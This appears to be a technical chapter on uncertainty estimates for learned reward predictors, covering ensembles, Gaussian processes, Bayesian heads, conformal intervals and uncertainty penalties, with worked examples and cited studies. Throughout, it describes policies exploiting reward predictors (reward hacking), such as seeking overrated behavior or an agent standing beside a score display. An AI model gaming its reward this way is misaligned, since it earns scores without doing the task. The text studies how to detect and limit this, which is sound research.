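Measuring the shared error requires scores from outside the ensemble, which have errors of their own. If the expert's scores have a noise variance of 1, comparing the five predictors with her scores adds 1 to the estimate of their shared error, because the same noise enters all five comparisons. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside scores, q₁ and q₂, with independent errors. After correcting for offsets, the average of (r̄ − q₁) × (r̄ − q₂), where r̄ is the ensemble's mean score, estimates the error variance of that mean without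 adding the noise. This doesn't work if the outside scores share errors, as they would if two experts watched the same video and both missed the hidden tuck.

This check can require very many labels. Afrin and Shihab also turned it into a guarantee for scores within a fixed range that doesn't assume normal tails, and tested it on grade-school math problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the margin for chance was about 0.61, so the guarantee was no tighter than the range of possible scores. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would have taken roughly 100,000 pairs.

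In another test, four reward models from three families were only as good as about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors have equal variances, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between them. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against a single held-out reward model, whose own mistakes would have raised the correlation.

On 120 math problems with 32 candidate answers each, the mean score of five reward models selected a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single model. The worst-case and uncertainty-penalized scores both reached 10.8 percent, but their advantage over the mean was too small to distinguish from chance. The language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3 percent of the time, so this was a weak test of the differences between methods.

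### Which errors disagreement can flag

Disagreement is most useful for detecting errors specific to individual members, such as random ones that put a mediocre attempt at the top of one member's ranking. Even for these errors, the ensemble's mean can be fairly accurate when the spread is large. If five members have independent errors of about one point, they will disagree by about a point, but their mean will typically be off by less than half a point. Avoiding every episode with a large spread would therefore rule out some good behavior.

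Disagreement reveals errors from spurious features only if the members learn different explanations of the same labels. In the earlier example, every labeled attempt had one pat per fold, and each fold was worth 4 points. Three members that learned 4 × folds, 4 × pats, and 2 × folds + 2 × pats would score ten pats without any folds at 0, 40 and 20, which clearly signals a problem. But ridge regression splits the weight evenly between folds and pats whichever of these attempts it uses, so members trained on different resamples would all score the ten pats at about 20, even though the labels are just as ambiguous.

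Disagreement can similarly miss errors in extrapolation. Members that use different kinds of formula might disagree about an episode with six smoothing strokes, but linear members all predict too high a return. When the policy produces a misleading camera image, all the members receive that same input, so they can agree on a wrong return.

An expert who scores only the episodes with the most disagreement will therefore tend to miss errors the members share. She should also label some episodes that the current policy produces often and every member scores highly.

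## What do Bayesian and Gaussian-process predictors offer with very few labels?

Before seeing any labels, a Bayesian predictor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Conditioning on the labels shifts probability toward the functions that fit them, which gives the *posterior*. The posterior's average is the predicted reward, and its spread measures epistemic uncertainty without relying on disagreement among several predictors. For behavior unrelated to any labeled episode, the posterior is as wide as the prior.

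### Gaussian-process regression

A *Gaussian process* is a prior under which the rewards of any group of episodes have a joint normal distribution. It needs a prior mean m, the reward expected before any labels, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the rewards of two episodes with features x and x′. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = v × exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

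Here v is the prior variance of each reward, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls as episodes become less alike. With v and ℓ both 1, the covariance is 0.61 between episodes one unit apart and 0.01 between episodes three units apart.

Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of labeled episodes, c the vector of kernel values between a new episode x and each labeled one, R the labels and σ² the variance of the label noise. The posterior for the new episode's reward is normal, with

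mean = m + cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(R − m)

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c.

Suppose there is no label noise, the prior mean is 0, and v and ℓ are 1. One labeled episode at x = 0 has a reward of 0, and another at x = 2 has a reward of 1. At x = 1, both entries of c are 0.607, and the formula gives each label a weight of 0.534. The mean is 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 1, or about 0.53. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.607, or about 0.35, so the standard deviation is 0.59. At x = 5, the nearer label has a weight of 0.011. The prediction is about 0.01 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, which is nearly the same as the prior.

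A straight line through the same two labels predicts 2.5 at x = 5 and keeps rising. The ridge regression predictor for smoothing strokes also extrapolated upward. Given labels of 1, 2 and 2 for one, two and three strokes, it predicted a return of 4.4 for six. With the settings above, a Gaussian process fitted to those three labels predicts 0.01 for six strokes. It predicts 1.66 if the prior mean is 1.67, the average label, and 9.9 if the prior mean is 10. A policy trained on the posterior mean would avoid six strokes when the prediction is 0.01 and seek them out when it is 9.9. Returning to the prior mean stops predictions from continuing to rise, but it keeps the policy from seeking out behavior far from the labels only if the prior mean is no higher than the reward of good labeled behavior.

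The variance depends on where the labeled episodes are, not on their rewards, so a surprising label doesn't by itself make the predictor less certain. If the label at x = 2 were 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation at x = 1 would still be 0.59, unless the learner re-estimated v or ℓ.

### Learning to grasp from a few ratings

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used a Gaussian process to teach a real five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small box weighted with metal bars. The robot had no camera and no information about the box. The policy set the hand's 15 joints, and the reward predictor took the fingertip forces as input. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials. It asked an expert to rate an attempt, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, only when the predictor's uncertainty was large compared with the estimated label noise.

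The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The last trial needed more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The old grasp stopped working, and the new ones the robot tried produced fingertip forces far from those in any rated attempt. The predictor's uncertainty rose, as it should when predictions return to the prior far from rated data. This triggered more requests for ratings, and the robot found another grasp.

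Daniel and colleagues also trained the robot on a hand-written reward for reaching a target total force. It learned to lift the box but not to keep it in its original orientation, which it had done when trained on the learned reward. They then reused the ratings from the first trial to teach the robot to grasp a wooden pestle. It succeeded without any new ratings, though they ran this test only once.

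In a follow-up, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) requested ratings based on how much each was expected to change the policy. A real robot learned to swing a pendulum upright in all three trials, using about eight ratings on average. In a simulated task where a path had to pass through two points, the best policy's return was 970 after 5 ratings, 998 after 10 and 999 after 20.

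Using so few ratings depended on a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers chose the features by hand, and for the real pendulum they reduced a whole episode to two numbers, one based on the height of the tip and one on the energy. They also provided the ratings themselves, so the results don't show how many ratings someone unfamiliar with the method would need. The policy trained only on the predicted mean, and its learning algorithm limited the KL divergence of each update. This limit kept new attempts close to previous ones, so the earlier ratings stayed relevant. The Gaussian process therefore only partly explains why so few ratings were enough.

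### Learning from comparisons

If the expert compares attempts instead of rating them, the posterior is no longer normal and the formulas above don't apply directly. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, assumed that the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is

Φ((R_A − R_B) / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry formula. They then used a *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable rewards and replaces the true posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They set the zero point by fixing the reward of one arbitrary reference point at zero.

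In a test of this, ten people each taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person secretly gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 comparisons, 15 for each of three methods and 5 for testing. At the end, they rated the shot that scored highest under each learned reward, using a scale from 1 to 9.

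| Reward predictor | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy on test comparisons | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. That explains why the linear predictor led to worse shots than the Gaussian process with random comparisons, even though the two were equally accurate. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear predictor learned faster, and the Gaussian process caught up after more comparisons.

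At 74 percent accuracy, about one prediction in four was wrong. The test was also easier than policy training usually is, because two numbers, speed and angle, describe every shot. Fifteen well-chosen comparisons can cover a two-dimensional space reasonably well, which leaves a policy few regions far from the labeled data to exploit.

### Kernels, dimensions and cost

A Gaussian process is only as reliable as its kernel. The table shows each method's predictions from the two labels in the earlier example, with one standard deviation where the method gives it.

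| Predictor | At x = 1 | At x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | 0.53 ± 0.59 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 4 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 1.59 ± 0.48 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 2.50 |

With the longer length scale, the predictor is much more certain and extrapolates much as the line did. If the true reward at x = 1 were 0.8, its prediction would be wrong by more than six of its own standard deviations. Daniel and colleagues chose the length scale that made the observed ratings most probable, which is standard practice, but several length scales may fit a handful of labels about equally well. Their paper left the effect of different kernels to future work.

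Having many features causes a different problem. Suppose an encoder produces 384 independent features, each with a variance of 1 across attempts. The squared distance between two attempts is then about 768. With ℓ = 1, their covariance is about e⁻³⁸⁴, so the predictor returns the prior for every unlabeled attempt. With ℓ = √384, the covariance is about 0.37 for almost every pair, so the predictor treats all attempts as about equally similar. Giving each feature its own length scale lets the predictor ignore irrelevant features, but ten labels are too few to estimate 384 length scales.

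Having few inputs helped in Daniel and colleagues' experiment with a simulated arm. The arm learned to reach its target when the Gaussian process predicted reward from five joint angles. A common alternative, which predicts reward from the policy's 100 parameters and uses the predictions to choose the next attempt, had not found a good solution after 50 ratings. Bıyık and colleagues also assumed few features, and noted that someone still has to design them.

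The best-known drawback of Gaussian processes is the amount of computation they need, which matters least when there are few labels. Inverting K takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of labels, or about a million for 100 labels and 10¹⁵ for 100,000. An exact Gaussian process is therefore practical with 100 scored robot attempts, but features on which the kernel works well are much less likely to be available.

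### A Bayesian linear head

One compromise is to take the features from a pretrained encoder and make only the linear head Bayesian. The prior gives each of the head's weights a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. For numerical scores with a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution with penalty λ. For an episode with feature vector z, the standard deviation of the predicted reward is

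√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI

and the sum runs over the labeled episodes. H is large in directions that the labels cover well, so uncertainty is small there.

In the smoothing example, H is 1² + 2² + 3² + 1 = 15, so the prediction of 4.4 for six strokes has a standard deviation of 6/√15, or about 1.5. If returns level off at 2, the prediction is wrong by about 1.5 standard deviations, whereas the resampled ensemble is wrong by about four of its own.

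The larger gain is on features that never vary across the labeled attempts. If the towel was never in the air in those attempts, the weight for being in the air keeps its prior variance of 1, whereas every member of the ridge ensemble set that weight to zero. The predicted score for an attempt with two strokes then has a standard deviation of 0.52 if the towel is on the table and 1.13 if it is in the air.

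The posterior also shows which explanations the labels cannot separate, such as folds and pats when every labeled attempt had one pat per fold. Suppose those attempts had one, two and three folds, and each fold earned 4 points while pats earned none. With λ = 1, the head predicts 19 for ten pats without any folds, with a standard deviation of 7. That standard deviation signals uncertainty but is too small, since the true reward is 0. The prior gives the weights a standard deviation of 1, while the true weight of a fold is 4. If the prior's standard deviation is 4 instead, the prediction is 20 with a standard deviation of 28. The labels determine which direction in weight space is uncertain, but the amount of uncertainty in that direction depends only on the prior.

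Unlike a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a linear head also doesn't return to the prior mean far from the labeled episodes. In the smoothing example, both the prediction and its standard deviation grow in proportion to the number of strokes. Each stroke still adds 0.22 points after subtracting two standard deviations, so a policy trained on this cautious score would also keep smoothing forever.

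For comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives the same formula for uncertainty with a different H,

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI,

where uᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first one wins. A comparison whose outcome the predictor considers a toss-up adds the most information, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to a head with about 512 parameters on a frozen language model. The learner trains the reward model as usual and calculates the uncertainty afterward. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), scoring a response then takes one run of the model plus a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of features.

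When the encoder is frozen, the uncertainty covers only the head's weights, not details that the encoder missed. Some methods also apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters inside the model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

### How the methods compare in RewardUQ

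*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for language reward models. It tested four methods.

| Method | Source of uncertainty | Language model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small neural networks | Frozen | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters | Adapted | 4 billion |
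| Dropout | 20 random masks, each switching off some features | Fine-tuned | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Posterior over one head's weights | Frozen | 32 billion |

The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward head. It calculates a response's reward from how much more likely the response is under the tuned model than under the original.

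The researchers trained each method on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models or versions that another group had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

Each method gave every response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident mistakes:

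C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − M / ((1 − A) + 0.2A),

where A is overall accuracy, C is the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and M is the share that are confident and wrong.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on the 62,000-comparison set. Both methods with frozen features improved greatly when they started from a model already trained to predict rewards. They did worse than the two methods that changed the model itself when they started from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

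On two general-purpose models examined more closely, all the methods were similarly well calibrated, with predicted preference probabilities differing from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The ensemble of heads was less stable at the largest size, where the error in its bounds rose sharply.

A usefully cautious predictor can score lower on the main measure than an overconfident one. Suppose two predictors are both right on 80 of 100 pairs. The first is confident on 40 of its correct predictions and 4 of its mistakes, and scores 0.37. The second is confident about everything and scores 0.40, although 20 percent of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with 9 percent for the first. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the measure involves such trade-offs.

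Checking whether two intervals overlap also ignores uncertainty that the responses share. In the towel example, airborne attempts with one and two strokes have standard deviations of 1.03 and 1.13, so their intervals overlap heavily. But the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards is only 0.26, because the unknown effect of being in the air cancels out. The interval widths weren't comparable across methods either, because the intervals extended half a standard deviation on each side for the Bayesian head but two for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. The Bayesian calculation also left out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation, which makes H larger and the estimated uncertainty smaller.

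Even the smallest training set was hundreds of times larger than a typical expert's labeling budget, so the ranking may not hold with 100 labels. With so few labels, a Bayesian head's prior matters more, which might help it, but the prior could also be wrong.

The researchers deliberately trained no policies on these predictors, to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of policy training. RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, so it contains none of the outputs that a policy would find by optimizing against these predictors.

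## Can conformal prediction guarantee intervals around predicted rewards?

The reliability of a Bayesian predictor's intervals depends on its prior and kernel. *Conformal prediction* instead sets the width of its intervals from the errors a predictor makes on held-out labels. It works with any predictor, however poor, and assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. But it requires new episodes to come from the same source as the held-out ones, which stops being true once a policy trains on the predictor's scores.

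### The margin from held-out errors

The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Set aside n labeled episodes and fit the predictor to the others.
2. Compute the predictor's error |R − R̂| on each of the n held-out episodes.
3. Choose α, the share of intervals that may miss the true reward.
4. Sort the errors and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
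5. Give each new episode the interval from R̂ − q to R̂ + q.

Suppose we hold out 19 of the towel robot's labeled attempts and want 90 percent intervals, so α is 0.1. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the margin is the 18th smallest error, which is the second largest. If that error is 1.3 points, an attempt with a predicted score of 6 gets an interval from 4.7 to 7.3.

A new attempt brings the number of errors to 20. If all 20 attempts are random draws from the same policy, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. Choosing the 18th error means the interval contains the true reward whenever the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20.

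With n = 8 held-out labels and α = 0.1, the formula sets the margin to the 9th smallest error, but there are only 8 errors, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin needs n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 9 held-out labels for 90 percent intervals, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. At these minimums the margin equals the largest error, so one badly scored attempt sets the width of every interval.

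The robot cannot also use the held-out labels to adjust its predictor, because the intervals would then be too narrow.

Conformal intervals also have to allow for noise in the labels, because they should contain the outcome itself. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, distinguish such prediction intervals from confidence intervals, which should contain the average outcome. If the expert's scores for identical attempts vary normally with a standard deviation of one point, even a perfect predictor needs a margin of about 1.6 points on each side for 90% coverage. A wide interval can therefore reflect an inconsistent expert rather than a shortage of labels.

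### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true reward) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. It requires the held-out episodes and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The probability is an average over random draws of the held-out set and of the new episode.

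The share of new true rewards that the intervals contain, their *interval coverage*, varies from one held-out set to another. With 19 labels, its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and there is about an 8 percent chance that the margin will be so small that coverage falls below 80 percent. With 99 labels, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each kind of episode either. In the earlier example, 99 percent of attempts are drags, with errors of around 0.1 points, and 1 percent are flings, with errors of around 4. About 98 percent of the time, at most one of the 19 held-out attempts is a fling, so the margin comes from a drag's error. The intervals then miss nearly every fling but still reach 90 percent coverage overall because they contain about 91 percent of the drags.

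*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) points out that no method can guarantee exact interval coverage for every kind of episode without further assumptions. But a learner can calibrate intervals separately for a few groups chosen in advance. For 90 percent intervals on flings, the towel robot would need nine held-out flings, and finding them by random labeling would take about 900 labels.

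Intervals can also vary in width between episodes. In a common version, the predictor outputs a low and a high estimate, and the error is the distance by which the true reward falls outside them, counted as negative if it falls between them. The learner moves both ends outward by the margin, or inward if the margin is negative. Intervals are wider for episodes with more uncertain predictions, but the guarantee still holds only on average across episodes.

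### Weighting the held-out episodes for a new policy

Policy training breaks exchangeability because new episodes no longer come from the policy that produced the held-out ones. If training increases flings from 1 percent of attempts to 80 percent, intervals that miss the true reward on nearly every fling will contain it at most about 20 percent of the time overall.

Taufiq and colleagues describe the standard repair, which dates from 2019. It gives each episode x the weight

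w(x) = π(x) / π_ref(x),

the probability of the episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The way the towel responds to each action is the same under both policies, so it cancels. That leaves the product over all steps of π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t), which the learner can calculate if it knows both policies' action probabilities.

Each held-out error then counts in proportion to its weight. The new episode's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large and includes its weight in the total. The margin is the smallest error at which the weights, added in order from the smallest error up, reach a share 1 − α of the total. When every weight is 1 and n is 19, this is again the 18th smallest error.

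Unequal weights reduce the amount of evidence. Suppose one of the 19 held-out attempts has a weight of 10 and the other 18 have weights of 0.5. A standard measure of the effective number of episodes is

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 19² / (10² + 18 × 0.5²) = 361 / 104.5,

or about 3.5. The margin now depends heavily on one attempt, which holds more than half of the total weight.

The problem is worse for new attempts that resemble the heavily weighted one. Such an attempt also has a weight of 10, which is 34 percent of the combined weight of 29. Because this share exceeds 10 percent, the margin is infinite. Judging by the held-out weights, such attempts make up about half of what the new policy does, so about half of its intervals would be uninformative.

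The interval for an episode with weight w is finite only if the held-out weights add up to at least w(1 − α)/α. Weights average 1 over the old policy's episodes, so a finite 90 percent interval needs roughly 9 × w held-out labels. The table applies this rule to several changes in policy.

| Change in policy | Largest weight | Held-out labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Keep the higher-scoring of 2 attempts | 2 | 18 |
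| Actions 1.01 times as likely, for 400 steps | 54 | 480 |
| Flings go from 1 to 80 percent | 80 | 720 |
| Keep the highest-scoring of 100 attempts | 100 | 900 |
| Actions 1.1 times as likely, for 50 steps | 117 | 1,060 |

A ratio of 1.1 is barely noticeable for a single action, but over 50 actions it compounds to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The 19 held-out labels are enough to choose the better of two attempts, but little more.

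The weights also require that the old policy sometimes do everything the new one does. Otherwise the weight, like the KL divergence, is infinite. The expert must also give the same average score to the same recording whichever policy produced it. The agent that stood beside the score display violates this condition if the recording doesn't show its position, and no weight based on the recording can correct for that.

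### Intervals for one reward in a bandit

Taufiq and colleagues worked with contextual bandits, tasks with a single decision, such as which website to recommend to a user. Their interval covers the one reward that a new policy will receive for a given user, before the policy has chosen its action. The calculation therefore averages over the possible actions, and the weight becomes the probability of a reward y under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Because this weight depends on y, the method tests each reward in a list of possible values and keeps those that pass.

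The learner rarely knows these weights. With estimated weights ŵ, the guaranteed coverage falls to 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error in ŵ under the old policy. If the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, a nominal 90 percent interval has guaranteed coverage of only 80 percent. Taufiq and colleagues estimated the weights by modeling the reward from each action, so the guarantee again depends on the accuracy of a reward model.

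In an artificial test with four actions and 5,000 held-out records, the interval coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 90 to 85 percent as the new policy diverged from the old one. With estimated weights, coverage stayed at 90 or 91 percent, and the intervals widened by about 10 percent. On a dataset of website rankings, however, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 91 to 96 percent as the policies diverged. A change of policy can therefore make old intervals too wide as well as too narrow. Training on predicted reward is more likely to make them too narrow, because it favors episodes that the predictor overrates.

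Zhang, Shi and Luo avoided modeling the rewards. For each record, they drew an action with probabilities proportional to π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s), where π is the new policy and π_ref the old one, and kept the record only if the draw matched the action actually taken. For a given context, the rewards in the remaining records have the distribution that the new policy would produce. Discarding records also changes the distribution of contexts, which a weight based on the context alone corrects. The guarantee holds for any number of records if the old policy's probabilities are known, as they are when the learner trained that policy.

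The method extends to the return from several decisions, but a record then has to match at every step. If half the records match at each step, only about 10 of 10,000 are left after ten steps.

### Intervals for a whole return

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) adapted the weighted method to longer tasks. Its interval covers the total reward of one finite episode from a given starting state. The method estimates the weight for a possible return by averaging the products of per-step ratios over recorded episodes with that starting state and return.

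Foffano and colleagues also calibrated the lower and upper ends of the interval separately, allowing a miss rate of α/2 at each end, so that the interval could shift. The usual error measure keeps the interval centered on the old policy's return, so it has to widen on both sides even if the new policy only does better.

Foffano and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that decides how much stock to order each day for 20 or 40 days. The old policy acted at random 40 percent of the time, and the new policies 15 to 65 percent. Over 20 days, the usual measure reached the 90 percent target only with wider intervals than the new measures gave. The weights could still become extreme. For a policy that acts at random 65 percent of the time, the ratio for a random-looking action is up to 0.65/0.40, or 1.625, which multiplies to about 270 million over 40 days. An episode with that weight would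 almost never occur, but a few very large weights are enough to make estimation difficult. They warned that a neural network trained to predict such weights will mostly learn to output zero.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) addresses this problem for tasks with no fixed end. Its interval covers the discounted return from a given state. The method adds up the recorded rewards for only k steps, then draws the remainder from a learned model of future returns. The weights multiply over only those k steps, so a ratio of 1.1 per step gives a weight of 1.6 for k = 5, instead of 117 for 50 steps.

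The price is a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit of many calibration episodes. Interval coverage is then at least 1 − α minus the error in the weights and minus

√(2L × γᵏ × W),

where L is the highest value of the return's probability density and W is the average distance between the true and modeled returns, in the worst state. Suppose returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, so L is about 0.4, and W is 0.1 points. With γ = 0.8 and k = 5, the term is 0.16, so a nominal 90 percent interval has guaranteed coverage of at most 74 percent. With γ = 0.99, the figure is about 62 percent. A larger k reduces this term but makes the weights harder to estimate.

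Interval coverage was much better than the bound. In two small simulated problems with γ = 0.8 and k from 1 to 5, coverage stayed close to 90 percent, while intervals taken directly from the learned model had lower coverage. However, the new policies differed only slightly from the old ones. In one problem, the probability of leaving a state changed from 0.4 to 0.5.

All these methods use recorded true rewards for calibration, though Gan and colleagues use them only for the first k steps of each return. A robot that fills in missing rewards with predictions and calibrates on the results would get intervals for its predicted return, which could be far from the true return.

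### Interval widths as a training signal

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) puts conformal intervals around a language reward model's scores. Each interval is for the reward of a single response to a single prompt. The model predicts quantiles of that reward, such as the value it has a 10 percent chance of falling below. Calibration determines how many neighboring gaps between quantiles an interval must include.

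During policy training, they treat the width of the interval as noise. Training normally standardizes the scores within a group of responses, and their method multiplies the result for response i by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise varianceᵢ).

In the paper's example, a wordy response to a request for a brief tip scores 20, while a good response scores 8. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary training encourages the wordy response and discourages the good one. If the wordy response has a very wide interval, the multiplier nearly eliminates that encouragement. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean, so the good response remains slightly discouraged. The multiplier also reduces the influence of responses on which human raters disagree, even if the model predicts the average rating well.

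The proof assumes that the policy's new responses are exchangeable with the held-out data, but training the policy makes this false. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable. Their main experiments are offline and use three datasets of rated responses. On each dataset, they kept the half of the test examples with the narrowest intervals and measured the reward model's error on that half. On one dataset, the average error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.46 for the best of the other methods and 0.60 for a model with no uncertainty estimate, measured on a random half. This is good evidence that the widths help to sort a fixed set of responses by reliability, but it does not test the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking.

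### When the predictor also selects the policy

An ordinary conformal guarantee fails once episodes are selected by predicted score. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 1 point for true rewards and 0.5 points for the predictor's errors, so a 90 percent interval extends about 0.82 points either side of the prediction. Because of selection bias, that interval contains the true reward only about 72 percent of the time for the best-scoring of 100 attempts, and about 47 percent for the best of 10,000.

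Weighting can correct for this. It also works for a policy trained on the predictor's scores, even one that exploits the predictor, because such a policy can be treated like any other new policy as long as the held-out labels had no part in the training. The guarantee then holds on average over that policy's episodes, provided that the weights are exact. In practice, strong optimization makes the weights so large that most intervals become infinite.

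The guarantee fails if the held-out labels also influence the choice of policy. Suppose the robot calculates intervals for ten candidate policies and deploys the one whose interval has the highest lower bound. A policy can be chosen because its held-out errors happened to be small. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the intervals to select a policy invalidates their coverage guarantee. Pan and colleagues' method has the same problem from the first update because the calibrated widths affect training.

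Prinster and colleagues' own method, published in March, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It limits a *risk*, the average of some bounded loss over everything the deployed policy does, and gives no interval for a reward. The method starts with a policy π_ref whose risk is already acceptable and an optimized policy π whose risk is unknown. It mixes them by taking

min(π(a | s), β × π_ref(a | s))

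for each action and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimized one. The learner raises β from its lowest value and stops before the weighted estimate of risk exceeds the limit. In that estimate, the next episode always counts as having the worst possible loss.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the towel tears and 0 otherwise, and the risk limit is 10 percent. The safe policy flings in 1 percent of attempts, the optimized one flings in 80 percent, and drags never tear the towel. If 99 held-out attempts from the safe policy include no flings, the method allows flings in up to 10 percent of attempts. This is the right share when nobody knows how often flings tear the towel, because the risk would be 10 percent if every fling did. If one of the 99 attempts was a fling that tore the towel, the method allows flings in only about 5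 percent.

A single label can thus halve β, and the guarantee depends on how often that happens. Prinster and colleagues proved that the selected policy's risk is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss and ε is a bound on the average relative change in β when one calibration episode replaces another. If ε is 0.1 in the towel example, the guaranteed limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. The proof also needs exact weights, while the practical version approximates them.

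In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modeled on biological molecule design. Without the method, more than 80 percent of the sequences soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept that share near the chosen limit. Moderate limits above 60 percent slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

Prinster and colleagues' method is the only one of these conformal methods whose guarantee accounts for selecting the policy on the calibration data. It could in principle apply to predictor exploitation, with a loss of 1 whenever the predictor overrates an episode by more than a point. The guarantee would then limit the share of the selected policy's episodes that are overrated by that much. The experiments used other losses, such as broken rules, so it is unknown how much the policy could improve under such a limit with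 100 labels.

Weights are unnecessary if the expert labels new attempts. Once the expert has scored 19 random attempts by the finished policy, split conformal prediction again gives valid 90 percent intervals for that policy's attempts, until the robot resumes training.

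## What does penalizing uncertain rewards guarantee?

Ensembles, Bayesian predictors and conformal intervals all attach an uncertainty to a predicted reward. The usual way to use that uncertainty in training is to subtract it. The policy then trains on a *lower confidence bound*,

r̃ = r̂ − kσ,

where r̂ is the predicted reward, σ is its uncertainty, and the multiplier k sets how cautious the learner is. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty for ensembles is a close relative.

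Suppose behavior A has a predicted reward of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and behavior B has a predicted reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Without a penalty, the policy picks B. Subtracting k times the uncertainty changes the rewards to 0.7 − 0.05k for A and 0.9 − 0.3k for B, so the policy switches to A once k exceeds 0.8. With k = 1, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.6.

B may be the better choice. If the predictor's errors average zero for both behaviors, B earns 0.2 more on average. The case for A is stronger if B was picked for having the highest score among many behaviors. Suppose B is the highest-scoring of 1,000 untested behaviors that all truly earn 0.6, and the errors in their scores are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. B will score almost exactly 0.9 but earn only 0.6. With k = 1, none of the 1,000 can have a penalized reward above 0.6, so the policy picks A.

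### From a bound on reward to a bound on loss

The guarantee assumes that no prediction is off by more than kσ. The penalized reward is then never above the true reward, and never below it by more than 2kσ. Let V(π) be the true return of policy π, Ṽ(π) its return under the penalized reward, and U(π) the total of kσ over its episodes, all averaged and discounted in the same way. For the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂:

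1. The penalized reward never exceeds the true reward, so V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂).
2. Training maximizes penalized return, so the learned policy's penalized return is at least the best policy's, apart from the learning algorithm's own error ε. That gives Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π*) − ε.
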